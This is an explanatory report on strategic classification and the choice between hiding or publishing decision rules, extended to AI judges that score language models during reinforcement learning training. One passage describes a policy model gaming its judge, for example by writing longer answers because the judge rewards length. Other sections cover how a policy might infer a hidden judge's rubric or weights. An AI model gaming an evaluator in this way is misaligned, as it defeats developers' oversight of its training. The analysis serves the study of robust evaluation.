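# Hidden classifiers, strategic agents and secret AI judges

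## What it means to hide a classifier or an AI judge

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, such as a bank's test for granting loans or a spam filter. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects, called agents, spend effort or money to change their features and get a better result. In the United States, even creditworthy people open credit lines just to raise their credit scores, as Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. When enough agents do this, a feature that used to predict repayment stops predicting it, and the bank makes more mistakes than it expected from its historical data.

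The decision-maker (whoever sets the classifier and wants its verdicts to be correct) can design the rule with the agents' reactions in mind. It can also keep the rule secret, as is common in credit scoring. Developers of language models now face a similar choice when they use one model, an AI judge, to score another model's answers and train the second model to score higher. They can choose how much information about the judge enters that training.

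### A bank, its applicants and a threshold

The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which begins with the example of a school admissions office. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so the office might want to use it. But parents who learn of this can buy books nobody reads.

Their model is a game with two moves. The decision-maker goes first and commits to a classifier f, which returns +1 for "accept" and −1 for "refuse". An agent with true features x then chooses the features u to present, and picks the u that maximises

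f(u) − c(x, u)

where c(x, u) is the cost of moving from x to u. This choice is the agent's best response. Going from refusal to acceptance is worth 2, the distance from −1 to +1, so an agent moves only if some accepted point lies within reach for a cost below 2, and then it takes the cheapest one. An agent whom f already accepts stays put. The decision-maker's error comes from the position after the move: it is the share of agents for whom the verdict on u differs from the correct verdict on the original x. Game theorists call this order of play, in which one side commits and the other responds, a Stackelberg game.

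Suppose a bank scores 1,000 applicants, whose initial scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only those who start above 60 will repay a loan. Applicants can raise their scores at a cost of 1 unit per ten points, without becoming any likelier to repay. A loan is worth 2 units to them, so nobody will raise their score by 20 points or more. If the bank publishes a threshold of 60, everyone who starts above 40 gets a loan. The bank then lends to 600 people, 200 of whom default, so it misclassifies 20% of the applicants. If it publishes a threshold of 80 instead, only applicants who start above 60 can reach it for less than the loan is worth, so the bank lends only to the 400 who will repay.

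The threshold of 80 makes this classifier robust, meaning that the bank chose it to be accurate after agents have responded. Hardt and colleagues showed that raising the threshold in this way is the best policy when costs are separable, which means that the cost of a move is a number for the end point minus a number for the starting point. The decision-maker then needs only a threshold s on the end point's number, which in effect accepts everyone whose starting number is above s − 2. For the bank, s is 8 units, or 80 points, and s − 2 is 6 units, the honest cut-off of 60. For costs without this structure, finding even a nearly optimal classifier can be computationally infeasible. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier once spammers gamed even a little, although the cost function was only roughly right.

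The more accurate threshold makes the applicants between 60 and 80 spend an average of 1 unit each to get a loan they would have got for nothing under the honest threshold. Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. In the example it rises from zero to half a unit, since half of the 400 qualified applicants must now spend something. Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of costs, the most accurate threshold is never below the honest one, and that any gain in accuracy over the honest threshold increases the burden.

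In the model, every move is gaming, a change that raises the score without raising true quality. But much real effort is improvement, which raises both. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) contrasts a student who changes schools for a better class rank with one who studies more. The difference is whether a feature causes the outcome or is only correlated with it. This matters for secrecy because a decision-maker that hides a criterion also withholds any useful advice it contains.

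### What agents have in place of the rule

Hardt and colleagues assumed that agents know the classifier f. They hoped that a published robust classifier might do as well as a secret one, but allowed that secrecy might sometimes be necessary. A rule is transparent if the decision-maker publishes it before agents act, and opaque if the decision-maker withholds it, so that agents must estimate it. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) model opacity by letting agents best-respond to their own estimate of f while the decision-maker classifies with f itself. They call the resulting change in the decision-maker's error the price of opacity.

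The quality of the estimate depends on the information agents have, which is often other people's results. A loan applicant knows which friends got loans and roughly what their finances looked like. In Germany, campaigners asked the public to donate their records so that they could reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. Ghalme and colleagues cite this effort as evidence that secrecy prompts people to investigate. Agents who rely on such results can't choose which ones they see, so an applicant whose friends were all refused has little idea where acceptance begins.

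In other cases, agents know past versions of the rule. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) give the example of centralised college admissions, where universities often publish the exact cut-off scores of earlier years. This year's applicants can prepare for last year's cut-off, or for an average of several years weighted towards recent ones, though the current cut-off may be different.

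Agents may also be able to test a classifier by trial and error. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes query access in its catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems and defines it as the ability to submit inputs to a model and receive its predictions. How much an agent learns this way depends on the form of the answer. If someone sends the bank a trial application at 70 points and the bank replies only "refused", the applicant learns that the threshold is above 70. If the bank also says that the application is ten points short, the applicant learns that the threshold is 80. If the bank reveals only that it prefers an application at 72 to one at 70, the applicant learns that a higher score is better but not where the threshold is. That is little help in passing a single loan threshold, but it may be most of what is needed for continual improvement, as in training a model.

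A decision-maker can also choose something between publishing the classifier and keeping it secret. It can release a set of candidate rules that includes the real one, add noise, or tell a refused applicant which change would have led to acceptance. It can also draw the classifier at random. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes the case where the decision-maker reveals the draw before agents act from the case where agents can respond only to the probabilities. Podimata's survey of this work found no standard model of partly informed agents, which is one reason results on secrecy are hard to compare.

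### How a model trains on a judge's scores

An AI judge is a model that scores another model's outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Developers use judges when no program can check the answer, as with medical advice. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, and the judge was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. A stronger model wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, working from a reference answer. In each training step, the policy produced 16 responses to a prompt, the judge scored each response, and a training algorithm adjusted the policy's weights (the numbers that determine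 its behaviour) to make responses that scored well relative to the others more probable. Reinforcement learning differs from training on example answers because the policy learns from scores on its own attempts.

The researchers computed the score in two ways. In the first, the judge decides whether the response satisfies each rubric item, and the score is the total weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight of all items. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall 0.9. If a rubric has one item of each type, a response that meets the essential item and avoids the pitfall but misses the other two gets 1.9 out of 2.9, or about 0.66. In the second method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. This looser method gave better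 results overall.

The distinction between gaming and improvement also applies to AI judges. A policy has improved if it learns to mention a dangerous drug interaction, but it has gamed the judge if it learns to write longer answers because the judge scores them higher. Gunjal and colleagues observe that scoring models built from human preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting, and they offered rubrics partly as a remedy.

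In this loop, the policy receives the prompt but not the rubric. The judge receives the prompt, the response and the rubric, and returns only a score, which is used to adjust the policy's weights. In strategic classification terms, the judge is therefore opaque by default, and the policy has query access that returns scores. The developer picks the prompts, but the policy generates the responses. One pass through 20,000 prompts at 16 responses each yields 320,000 scored attempts, whereas a loan applicant might manage two or three.

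A policy can also get information about a judge in other ways. A developer may put the rubric in the prompt. The policy's pretraining data may also contain text about the judge, which is plausible because Gunjal and colleagues released their rubrics publicly.

### The parts of a judge

"Keeping the judge secret" can refer to any of six things, and a developer can hide some of them while disclosing others.

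- The weights of the judge. Anyone who holds them can run the judge in private without limit and calculate which changes to a response would raise its score. NIST calls attacks with this degree of knowledge white-box, and those with query access and little else black-box. If the judge is an open-weight model, its weights are public and a developer can hide only the fact that this model is the judge.
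- The prompt, that is, the instructions under which the judge works. They fix the scale, for example, and whether the judge rules item by item or on the response as a whole.
- The rubric, which a developer can also withhold in part. The training method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out about 30% or about 50% of the criteria when it computes scores during training.
- The identity of the judge. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with five different judges and found that the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in scores. Two judges with the same rubric are thus not interchangeable, and a judge's name may be informative even to someone who has read the rubric.
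- The reasons for a score. A judge can write an explanation for each criterion as well as a verdict on it, and *Autorubric* (2026) keeps the two apart, with only the scores serving as the training signal.
- The score itself. Training needs some signal, so the developer cannot withhold this training score altogether, but can reduce it to a pass or fail, or to a comparison between responses. A developer can also keep a second, more trusted score out of training and use it only as a check. The experiments in *Rubric Dropout* included such a reference score, which came from a stronger judge of a different model family every 20 training steps.

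When the first five are hidden, the policy is still like an applicant who can apply as often as he likes and see his mark each time. Hiding the reference score is stricter, because training uses no feedback from it.

Researchers take three positions on what secrecy achieves. Ghalme et al. and Shao et al. argue that hiding a rule can harm the decision-maker, because agents who misjudge the rule respond in ways the decision-maker did not prepare for. Others hold that hiding can help. Podimata describes a model in which a decision-maker releases just enough information for qualified agents to pass, but too little for unqualified agents to game the rule. Hardt et al. held that secrecy is not a robust protection, because information about a classifier may leak and outsiders can often infer that information from the classifier's decisions.

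## The case against hiding: agents who misjudge the rule

Ghalme and colleagues argue that a bank with a robust classifier is usually wrong to see no reason to publish it. They call such a bank an "optimistic firm". It expects to be ready for applicants who discover the rule, and it reasons that gaming should be even less of a problem if they don't.

The bank in the earlier example raised its threshold from 60 to 80 because it expected every qualified applicant to climb to 80. Suppose an applicant starts at 65, believes the threshold is 79 and climbs to 79. The bank refuses him, although he would have repaid the loan. A robust rule works only if qualified people respond as the bank planned, and they need to know the rule to do that.

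### How a small misjudgement grows

Both sides in the model learn from data. The decision-maker has a sample of n people with their features and correct labels, and uses it to choose a classifier f, assuming that agents will respond to f itself. The agents have a random sample of m people with their features and f's verdicts on them. They fit their own classifier, g, to this sample and respond to g, but the decision-maker judges them with f.

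Write Δf(x) for the features that an agent with true features x presents after responding to f, and Δg(x) for the features that the same agent presents after responding to g. Let h(x) be the correct verdict. The error under opacity, err(f, g), is the share of people for whom f(Δg(x)) differs from h(x). If agents know the rule, the error is err(f, f). The price of opacity is the difference:

price of opacity = err(f, g) − err(f, f)

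Ghalme and colleagues explain the price of opacity using two sets of people. The disagreement set, S, contains everyone whose original features get different verdicts from f and g. Its share of the population is the standard measure of how well agents have learned the rule. The enlargement set, E, contains everyone whose final verdict depends on whether they knew the rule, meaning that f(Δf(x)) differs from f(Δg(x)).

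S can be tiny while E is huge, because people move before the decision-maker judges them. An agent who moves goes to the easiest point to reach that g accepts, which lies on the boundary of g. If f and g are similar but not identical, the strip where they disagree runs along that boundary. Agents from a wide range of starting points therefore end up in a narrow strip that was almost empty before anyone moved. This means an estimate can be accurate for the original population but wrong for many agents after they move.

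### Who gets a different verdict

Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone in E passes under transparency and fails under opacity (their Corollary 4). This is because an agent who knows f can still make any move they would have made relying on g. If that move leads to acceptance, the agent has an accepted point within reach, and so is also accepted when they know f. Misjudging a given rule therefore never gets an agent a loan that they would have been denied had they known the rule.

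This gives a simple rule for the sign of the price. When a member of E is qualified, hiding the classifier creates an error, because the decision-maker now refuses someone it would rightly have accepted. When a member of E is unqualified, hiding the classifier removes an error. Everyone outside E gets the same verdict either way. So:

price of opacity = share of people who are in E and qualified − share of people who are in E and unqualified

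To use this formula, one has to know who in E is qualified. Theorem 2 in the paper gives a condition that doesn't require this. Any unqualified person in E is someone whom f wrongly accepts under transparency, so the share of such people can't exceed err(f, f). Ghalme and colleagues split that error into two parts. The first is err(f\*, f\*), the error of the best classifier available to the decision-maker when agents know the rule. The second, ε1, is the extra error that comes from learning f from limited data. If E holds more than twice the total, its qualified members must outnumber its unqualified ones. The price is therefore positive whenever

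share of people in E > 2 err(f\*, f\*) + 2ε1

The condition is easier to meet when the decision-maker's classifier is good. If f makes no errors under transparency, E contains no unqualified people, and hiding f can only do harm. Ghalme and colleagues point out that when a firm keeps collecting data while its customers learn nothing new, its error under transparency falls but its price of opacity tends to rise. Throwing data away might narrow the gap, but would probably make the classifier worse.

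### A threshold missed by a tenth

The writer of this report calculated the percentages in the following example, which uses a setting that Ghalme and colleagues also used in an experiment. Each person has one feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the half of the population at 0 or above is qualified. Raising the feature by one unit costs 1 and acceptance is worth 2, so agents have a reach of 2. The robust threshold is therefore 2. If the decision-maker publishes it, everyone who starts above 0 moves up to at least 2, nobody who starts below 0 finds it worthwhile to do so, and the error is zero.

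Now suppose that the decision-maker hides the threshold and everyone misjudges it by 0.1.

| Believed threshold | Share of people in S | Qualified people refused | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (correct) | 0% | None | 0% |
| 1.9 | 0.6% | Those who start between 0 and 2 | 47.7% |
| 2.1 | 0.5% | Those who start between 0 and 0.1 | 4.0% |

If agents believe that the threshold is 1.9 when it is actually 2, everyone who starts between 0 and 1.9 moves to 1.9 and fails. Those who start between 1.9 and 2 think they already pass, so they stay put and also fail. The decision-maker accepts only the agents who started at 2 or above and rejects about 95% of those who are qualified. If agents instead believe that the threshold is 2.1, most of them move slightly farther than they need to and pass. Only those just above 0 lose out, because they could have reached 2 but think the threshold is too far away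 to be worth reaching.

The two mistakes are the same size, but the low estimate does twelve times as much damage. A high estimate would do as much damage only if agents believed the threshold was 4. Making a low estimate more accurate helps little. If agents believe the threshold is 1.99, S shrinks to about 0.05% of people, but the error is still 47.7%.

In a normal population split at its mean, the price of opacity can't exceed one half, because only qualified people in E add to it and they make up at most half of the population. The example nearly reaches this limit. Ghalme and colleagues write that the price can come arbitrarily close to 1, which can't be right.

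### Experiments with simulated agents

Ghalme and colleagues tested the theory in the same setting, replacing assumed beliefs with learned classifiers. The decision-maker trained the robust classifier of Hardt and colleagues on 4,000 labelled people. Each of 1,000 other people then estimated the rule by applying a standard learning method to a separate sample of 4 to 4,096 verdicts. The price of opacity was about 0.5 with very small samples. It fell as the samples grew, but levelled off near 0.3 at around 100 verdicts, even though the error in the agents' estimates had become negligible at around 30.

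The worked example suggests why the price of opacity stopped falling. A larger sample brings the estimate closer to the true threshold, but doesn't make it much more likely to be too high, which does little harm, rather than too low. If half the agents guess slightly low and half slightly high, the error is about 24% however close the guesses are. In a related experiment with one feature, the price was about 0.35 in roughly half the runs and zero in the others, which fits this explanation.

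The problem also occurs with more than one feature. When the researchers gave agents enough data to keep the error of their estimates at or below 1% with high probability, the price of opacity jumped between one feature and two. It then declined slowly and levelled off at around 150 features, but remained large throughout.

The second main experiment used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American platform where people lend to one another. The researchers described each request by six features that a borrower could change, such as the amount requested and the use of existing credit cards. An ordinary classifier that ignored gaming reached 84% accuracy when borrowers changed nothing. The robust classifier came close to that when borrowers knew the rule and responded to it. When borrowers had to estimate the rule from a few verdicts, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower, as low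 as if they had changed nothing. Even with 4,096 verdicts each, it was about 4 points lower.

Borrowers' mistakes changed as they saw more of the lender's verdicts. With 128 verdicts, some moved in the right direction and others in seemingly arbitrary ones. With 1,024, most moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of the boundary because they had not learned exactly how much the lender required.

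Prosper also had a social network, so the researchers could study what would happen if borrowers learned only from friends and friends of friends. They describe five users in detail. The first had many contacts, some approved and some refused, and correctly concluded that she would get her loan without changing anything. The second would also have been approved as she was, but most of her contacts had been refused, so she paid for changes she didn't need. The third had only one contact who hadn't been refused, and she misjudged the rule so badly that her changes turned an approval into a refusal. The fourth knew people who had been approved, but still fell just short. The fifth could have afforded to qualify, but wrongly thought it would cost too much and did nothing.

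Secrecy therefore hurts people with few useful contacts most, even if the lender applies the same rule to everyone. The researchers report that when qualified borrowers had few verdicts to learn from, the lender refused roughly half of those it would have approved had the rule been public.

The borrowers' features and social ties were real, but their responses were simulated, and each simulated borrower followed the estimated rule exactly. The researchers also treated Prosper's own credit grade, rather than repayment, as the correct verdict. The experiment shows that hiding the rule can substantially reduce accuracy in a realistic population if people behave as the model assumes, but it didn't test whether real borrowers do.

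### When the price is negative

The price of opacity can also be negative, which means that hiding helps. Suppose that the decision-maker in the normal example has slightly imperfect data and sets its threshold at 1.9 instead of 2. Under transparency, everyone above −0.1 gets in, including the 4% of people between −0.1 and 0 who aren't qualified. If the decision-maker hides the threshold and agents believe it is 2, those 4% give up, while everyone above 0 still passes. The error falls from 4% to zero, so the price of opacity is −4 percentage points. Here E contains only unqualified people and makes up 4% of the population, well short of the 8% that Theorem 2 requires.

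This lucky result depends on agents guessing high. If they believe the threshold is 1.8, they all fall short of 1.9 and the error rises to about 47%.

Ghalme and colleagues found a negative price of opacity in an experiment where the population was a mixture of two overlapping normal distributions, with means of 0 and 1. The price stayed clearly negative as agents received more data, so hiding the classifier must have kept out more unqualified people than qualified ones. The paper's case against secrecy is therefore strongest when the robust classifier is nearly perfect under transparency. It is weaker when the classifier lets in many unqualified people, as a rule that makes no allowance for gaming does.

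### Agents who allow for their own mistakes

The largest losses in the example come from agents who treat an estimate as a fact. They aim for exactly 1.9, although moving a little further would take very little effort compared with the value of acceptance. A cautious applicant who thinks the pass mark is about 79 would aim higher.

Ghalme and colleagues tested this with what they call safe agents. A safe agent works out the best response to the estimated rule and then goes a bit further in the same direction, as long as the total cost stays within the value of acceptance. The researchers tried margins of 0.02 and 0.2, which are 1% and 10% of the most an agent would spend. Suppose agents in the normal example believe the threshold is 1.9. With a margin of 0.02, they get to 1.92 and still fail, so the error stays at 47.7%. With a margin of 0.2, the error drops to 0.6% because nearly every qualified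 agent reaches 2. The only ones who fail are those who started between 1.9 and 2 and saw no need to move.

Agents who aim for the exact boundary fail if they guess even slightly low, but a safety margin protects them if it is larger than their error. On the Prosper data, margins reduced the extra error caused by hiding the rule for borrowers who had seen many verdicts. But eliminating it took a 10% margin and about 1,000 verdicts per borrower, far more verdicts than most people could learn from their friends.

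Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, compare agents who trust their information with agents who discount it. The decision-maker in their model gives each person a score, which is a weighted sum of features. Agents see the weights with random noise added. A naive agent takes these noisy weights at face value. A Bayesian agent starts with a belief about the weights and combines it with what she sees, giving less credence to a noisier signal. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and γ is that of her initial belief, she moves from her initial belief towards the signal by the fraction

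β = γ² / (γ² + σ²)

A version with one feature shows how much this matters (the numbers are again the writer's own). Let the true weight be 1 and let changing the feature by d cost d²/2. An agent who knows the weight changes the feature by 1, which raises the score by 1 at a cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. Now let the noise have a standard deviation of 2. A naive agent still raises the score by 1 on average, but the noise often leads her to change the feature too much or in the wrong direction. Her average cost is 2.5, for a net loss of 1.5. A Bayesian agent whose initial belief has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a β of 0.2. On average she raises the score by 0.2 at a cost of 0.1, for a net gain of 0.1.

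Avasarala and colleagues studied fairness between a group that can change its features easily and one that can't. For naive agents, they found that the difference in net benefit grows without limit as the noise increases, and the group that can change more easily ends up worse off. If changes take the second group twice as much effort in the one-feature example, its naive members lose only 0.75 on average, because they make smaller changes. For Bayesian agents, the difference stays bounded at every level of noise.

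These results concern agents' welfare and fairness, and do not directly measure the decision-maker's accuracy. The model also has no pass mark, so nobody can fall just short of one. Still, the results support the suspicion that the most extreme effects of secrecy depend on agents being naive.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) analyses Bayesian agents who do face a pass mark. Suppose agents think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within some range. If the range is narrower than their reach, everyone who can get to the top of it does so. If it is wider, nobody moves, because the added chance of acceptance from each extra unit of effort isn't worth that effort.

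In the normal example, cautious agents who think the threshold is somewhere between 1.7 and 2.1 all aim for 2.1. Their best guess is 1.9, as in the second row of the table, but the error is only 4.0% because they allow for being wrong. If their range is wider than 2, they stay where they are. The decision-maker then refuses every qualified person who started below 2, and the error returns to 47.7%. Caution reduces the price of opacity when agents are slightly unsure of the rule, but not when they know almost nothing about it.

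Uninformed agents are still the ones who lose, whether they are naive or Bayesian, because an informed agent can copy any feasible move they make. Cohen and colleagues prove a matching result for decisions based on a single score, when the threshold is at least as strict as the honest cut-off. In that setting, publishing the rule in full leads to the fewest refusals of qualified people, and releasing no information never leads to more acceptances of unqualified people than publishing does. A decision-maker that mainly fears refusing qualified applicants should therefore publish, while one that mainly fears accepting unqualified ones has some reason not to.

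The agents in Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, are more cautious still. They know a set of possible rules that includes the real one, and they move only if it is worth satisfying every rule in the set. They never move and then fall short, but they give up more often. Hikri and Rosenfeld show that when only the threshold is uncertain, the effect is the same as raising the cost of moving. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on how many of the people who give up are qualified, in line with the formula for the price of opacity.

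Even these agents can ruin a classifier built for transparency. Hikri and Rosenfeld trained a robust classifier on American census data to predict whether people had jobs, assuming that people would know the rule. They then simulated people knowing only a range for each of the classifier's weights. As the ranges widened, accuracy quickly fell to 50%. Half the people in the data had jobs, so a classifier that predicted nobody had a job would have done equally well. Classifiers trained to account for this uncertainty did much better.

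### A decision-maker who can predict the misjudgement

Secrecy does so much harm in these examples because the decision-maker plans for one response and gets another. Ghalme and colleagues also consider an "all-powerful" decision-maker, who knows exactly how agents will misjudge any rule it might choose. It knows a response function R such that agents who face the rule f act as if the rule were R(f). It can then look for the classifier with the lowest err(f, R(f)) instead of the lowest err(f, f). Ghalme and colleagues prove that, with enough data, it can get close to the best classifier in its class for those agents. The amount of data needed depends on the complexity of the classifier combined with the agents' response.

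In the normal example, such a decision-maker can eliminate all its errors. If it knows agents always guess 0.1 too high, it sets the threshold at 1.9. Agents then believe the threshold is 2, which only the qualified ones can reach. If it knows agents always guess 0.1 too low, it sets the threshold at 0. The agents below −0.1 who try to pass then stop at −0.1 and fail, while everyone at 0 or above passes without doing anything.

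But these two thresholds are 1.9 apart, almost the full reach of 2, and choosing the wrong one gives an error of about 47%. The decision-maker refuses nearly all qualified people if it uses a threshold of 1.9 and agents guess low, and accepts nearly all unqualified ones if it uses a threshold of 0 and agents guess high. To choose correctly, it has to know whether agents will guess too high or too low, even when their guesses are off by only 0.1. Ghalme and colleagues consider this knowledge unrealistic in most cases. A decision-maker that publishes its rule doesn't need it, because agents then respond to the rule itself.

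## The case against hiding a rule that keeps changing

The bank that Ghalme and colleagues studied sets its threshold once. Many decision-makers revise their rules as they learn from their mistakes, so applicants may know an earlier version but not the current one. Shao and colleagues found that hiding the current version can multiply the number of mistakes such a decision-maker makes.

### Agents who average the old rules

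In their model, agents arrive one at a time. In each round, the decision-maker sets a rule, one agent changes its features to try to pass, and the decision-maker gives its verdict. The decision-maker then learns whether the agent was qualified. It sees the features the agent presented but not the original ones, and it can revise the rule before the next agent arrives.

Agents see all the earlier rules in full and estimate the current one by taking a weighted average of them. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the history is long, the most recent of these rules gets 10% of the weight, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. Agents weight the earlier rules almost equally when γ is close to 1 and rely almost entirely on the most recent one when it is close to 0. They then move to whichever reachable point scores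 highest under this average.

A new rule therefore takes time to affect behaviour. If γ is 0.9, the rule must be in force for seven rounds before it outweighs all earlier rules combined.

### How the number of mistakes grows

Shao and colleagues describe the possible moves with a manipulation graph. It has a point for every possible set of features, and an arrow from one point to another if an agent can change the first set into the second. The out-degree, k_out, is the largest number of points an agent can reach from any one point. The in-degree, k_in, is the largest number of points from which agents can reach the same point.

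The results also depend on how hard the rule is to learn when agents can't change their features. The usual measure is the Littlestone dimension, d, which *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) explains is the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes in the worst case. Suppose the correct cut-off is one of eight candidates. A learner who always sides with the majority of the remaining candidates eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most three mistakes, and d is 3.

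Finally, the model assumes that one of the candidate rules makes no mistakes once agents respond to it, and the decision-maker has to find out which one. The table gives the worst-case number of mistakes without constants or logarithmic factors, so the figures on the right show only how the bounds scale.

| What agents know and do | Mistakes in the worst case | If d = 3, k_out = 5, k_in = 4 and γ = 0.9 |
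|---|---|---|
| They know the rule and stay put if they can't pass | d × k_out | 15 |
| They know the rule but may move even if they can't pass | d × k_in × k_out | 60 |
| They know only past rules | At most d × k_in × k_out / (1 − γ) | 600 |

Hiding the rule can thus add factors of k_in and 1/(1 − γ), the second of which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Shao and colleagues proved that each factor is unavoidable in some cases, but they did not prove that both can apply in full at once.

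The decision-maker can keep its mistakes to at most two per candidate rule, whatever γ is. It does this by accepting everyone whom any remaining rule would accept, and dropping a rule whenever it would have let in an unqualified agent. With eight possible cut-offs, hiding the rule can't cause a decision-maker who uses this method to make more than 16 mistakes. The larger bound matters when there are many candidate rules.

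### Losing track of where agents started

An agent who knows the rule and can't pass has no reason to change their features. When the decision-maker wrongly refuses such an agent, it sees their original features and can work out which candidate rules would have got the case right. Agents who don't know the rule may change their features anyway, because a different set looks slightly better to them. The decision-maker then sees only the changed features.

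Suppose the correct rule accepts only one of 200 end points, which are arranged in ten branches of 20. An agent at the head of a branch can move to any end point on that branch or to a hub that all ten branches share. The decision-maker starts by refusing everyone. If a qualified agent at the head of a branch stays put, the mistake reveals the right branch, and about 20 mistakes are enough to find the right end point. If the agent moves to the hub instead, the decision-maker makes the same mistake but can't tell which branch the agent came from. In the worst case, it has to eliminate the end points one at a time, which takes about 200 mistakes.

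This loss doesn't come from secrecy alone. The middle row of the table has the same factor of k_in even though agents know the rule there, because that setting lets agents who can't pass move for no reason. A decision-maker with a record of applicants' earlier features, such as last year's school transcripts, could also avoid much of the loss without publishing anything.

### Refusing people who follow a discarded rule

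Shao and colleagues derive the factor of 1/(1 − γ) from a graph made of many small stars, each with a centre and two leaves. Suppose each star is one of a university's 100 departments. Applicants start with course L on their record, with course R, or with neither. Those with neither can add one of the two, but nobody can swap L for R in one move. The correct rule accepts L in 99 departments and R in the other. Applicants are qualified if they start with the accepted course or with neither.

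If the university publishes its rules, it needs only one mistake to learn which department is the exception. It begins by accepting L everywhere. Eventually it makes a mistake in the exceptional department, by accepting an unqualified applicant with L or refusing a qualified one with R. It then switches that department to R and makes no further mistakes.

Now suppose the university hides its current rules, γ is 0.9, and every department has accepted L for a long time. The university makes the same first mistake and the same switch. But applicants who start with neither course see from the record that L has usually worked, so they take L. The university can refuse seven of these qualified applicants in a row before the average favours R, or 69 if γ is 0.99. Accepting both courses in the meantime doesn't help, because it lets in the unqualified applicants who started with L.

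So the university keeps making mistakes after it has found the perfect rule. For large sets of candidates, Shao and colleagues propose revising the rule less often. If γ is 0.9, the decision-maker keeps each rule until it has made 12 mistakes, and learns only from the twelfth. By then the older rules have less than a third of the weight, so the agent is responding to the current rule.

Shao and colleagues also considered agents who learn by trial and error, usually choosing the move with the best past average but occasionally trying another. With just two candidate rules and three points, the decision-maker's total mistakes can grow without limit, because agents never stop experimenting. Under common settings, the guaranteed number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Agents might make about 100 experimental moves in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million, so experiments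 become a smaller share of all decisions. Publishing the rule wouldn't help if agents kept experimenting anyway.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The bounds describe the worst possible sequence of agents. In the university example, all seven refusals happen only if the next seven applicants apply to the exceptional department. If applicants choose among the 100 departments at random, the delay causes at most 0.07 wrongful refusals on average, because the new rule gains weight in every round, whoever applies. The loss would be much larger if each round were an admissions year and thousands of people applied under the same rule.

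The worst case also relies on an opponent being able to predict the decision-maker's next rule. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* shows that choosing rules at random is a limited defence, even when agents see the rule before they act. Randomising can reduce mistakes over a short period, but once the number of rounds exceeds about d times the square of the largest number of moves open to any agent, it can't beat the d × k_out lower bound for predictable decision-makers. Keeping the draw secret makes things worse. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) compares a decision-maker's mistakes with those of the best fixed rule. The excess can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if agents respond only to the probabilities, but the decision-maker can keep it to a shrinking share of the rounds if agents see which rule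 was drawn.

Real agents may know less than the model assumes, or use what they know better. Lenders, for example, seldom publish old scoring formulas. But an applicant who can see that a department switched from L to R last year would probably take R rather than average over ten years of records. The decision-maker in the model must also know which moves are possible, although it doesn't see where agents start.

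The case for disclosure is strongest when a perfect rule exists, because secrecy then has no errors to remove. Ghalme and colleagues found a negative price of opacity, meaning that hiding the rule reduced errors, in a case where no perfect rule existed. Shao and colleagues leave that case open for hidden rules. For published rules, *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* gives a method whose excess mistakes grow no faster than they would if nobody gamed the rule. Without a matching result for hidden rules, nobody can say whether publishing or hiding is better when no perfect rule exists.

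### Who moves first when both sides adapt

Frequent revision hurts in this model because agents base their choices on the past. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) instead studied agents who learn from what happens after they move, and found that frequent revision can benefit both sides (*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*). Their agents can see the current rule, so the results are about how often a rule changes, not whether it is hidden.

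Zrnic and colleagues argue that whoever updates less often effectively moves first, whereas the standard model assumes the decision-maker always does. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers have time to find emails that get past it, so the filter's designer has moved first. If the designer instead retrains the filter every few hours and spammers rewrite their emails once a week, those emails spend most of the week facing a filter trained on them. Spammers then do best by choosing emails that will still get through after retraining, which makes them the first movers. Ride-hailing drivers have done something similar by logging off together to create a shortage, then returning once the pricing algorithm had raised fares.

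A one-feature version of the paper's linear regression example shows why both sides can gain. Each agent's true quality equals the feature's original value, which has mean 0 and variance 1 across agents. Each agent wants a high prediction and can raise the feature by up to 2. The decision-maker predicts quality by multiplying the presented value by a weight, and its loss is half the average squared error.

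If the decision-maker moves first, agents raise the feature by the full 2 whenever the weight is positive. The best weight is then only 0.2. Agents gain 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the decision-maker's loss is 0.4.

If agents move first and raise the feature by m, the decision-maker responds with a weight of 1/(1 + m²). Agents therefore gain m/(1 + m²), which is highest when m is 1. They don't go further because the decision-maker would reduce the weight enough to lower their gain. At m = 1, their gain rises to 0.5 and the decision-maker's loss falls to 0.25. If agents couldn't raise the feature by more than 1, the order wouldn't matter.

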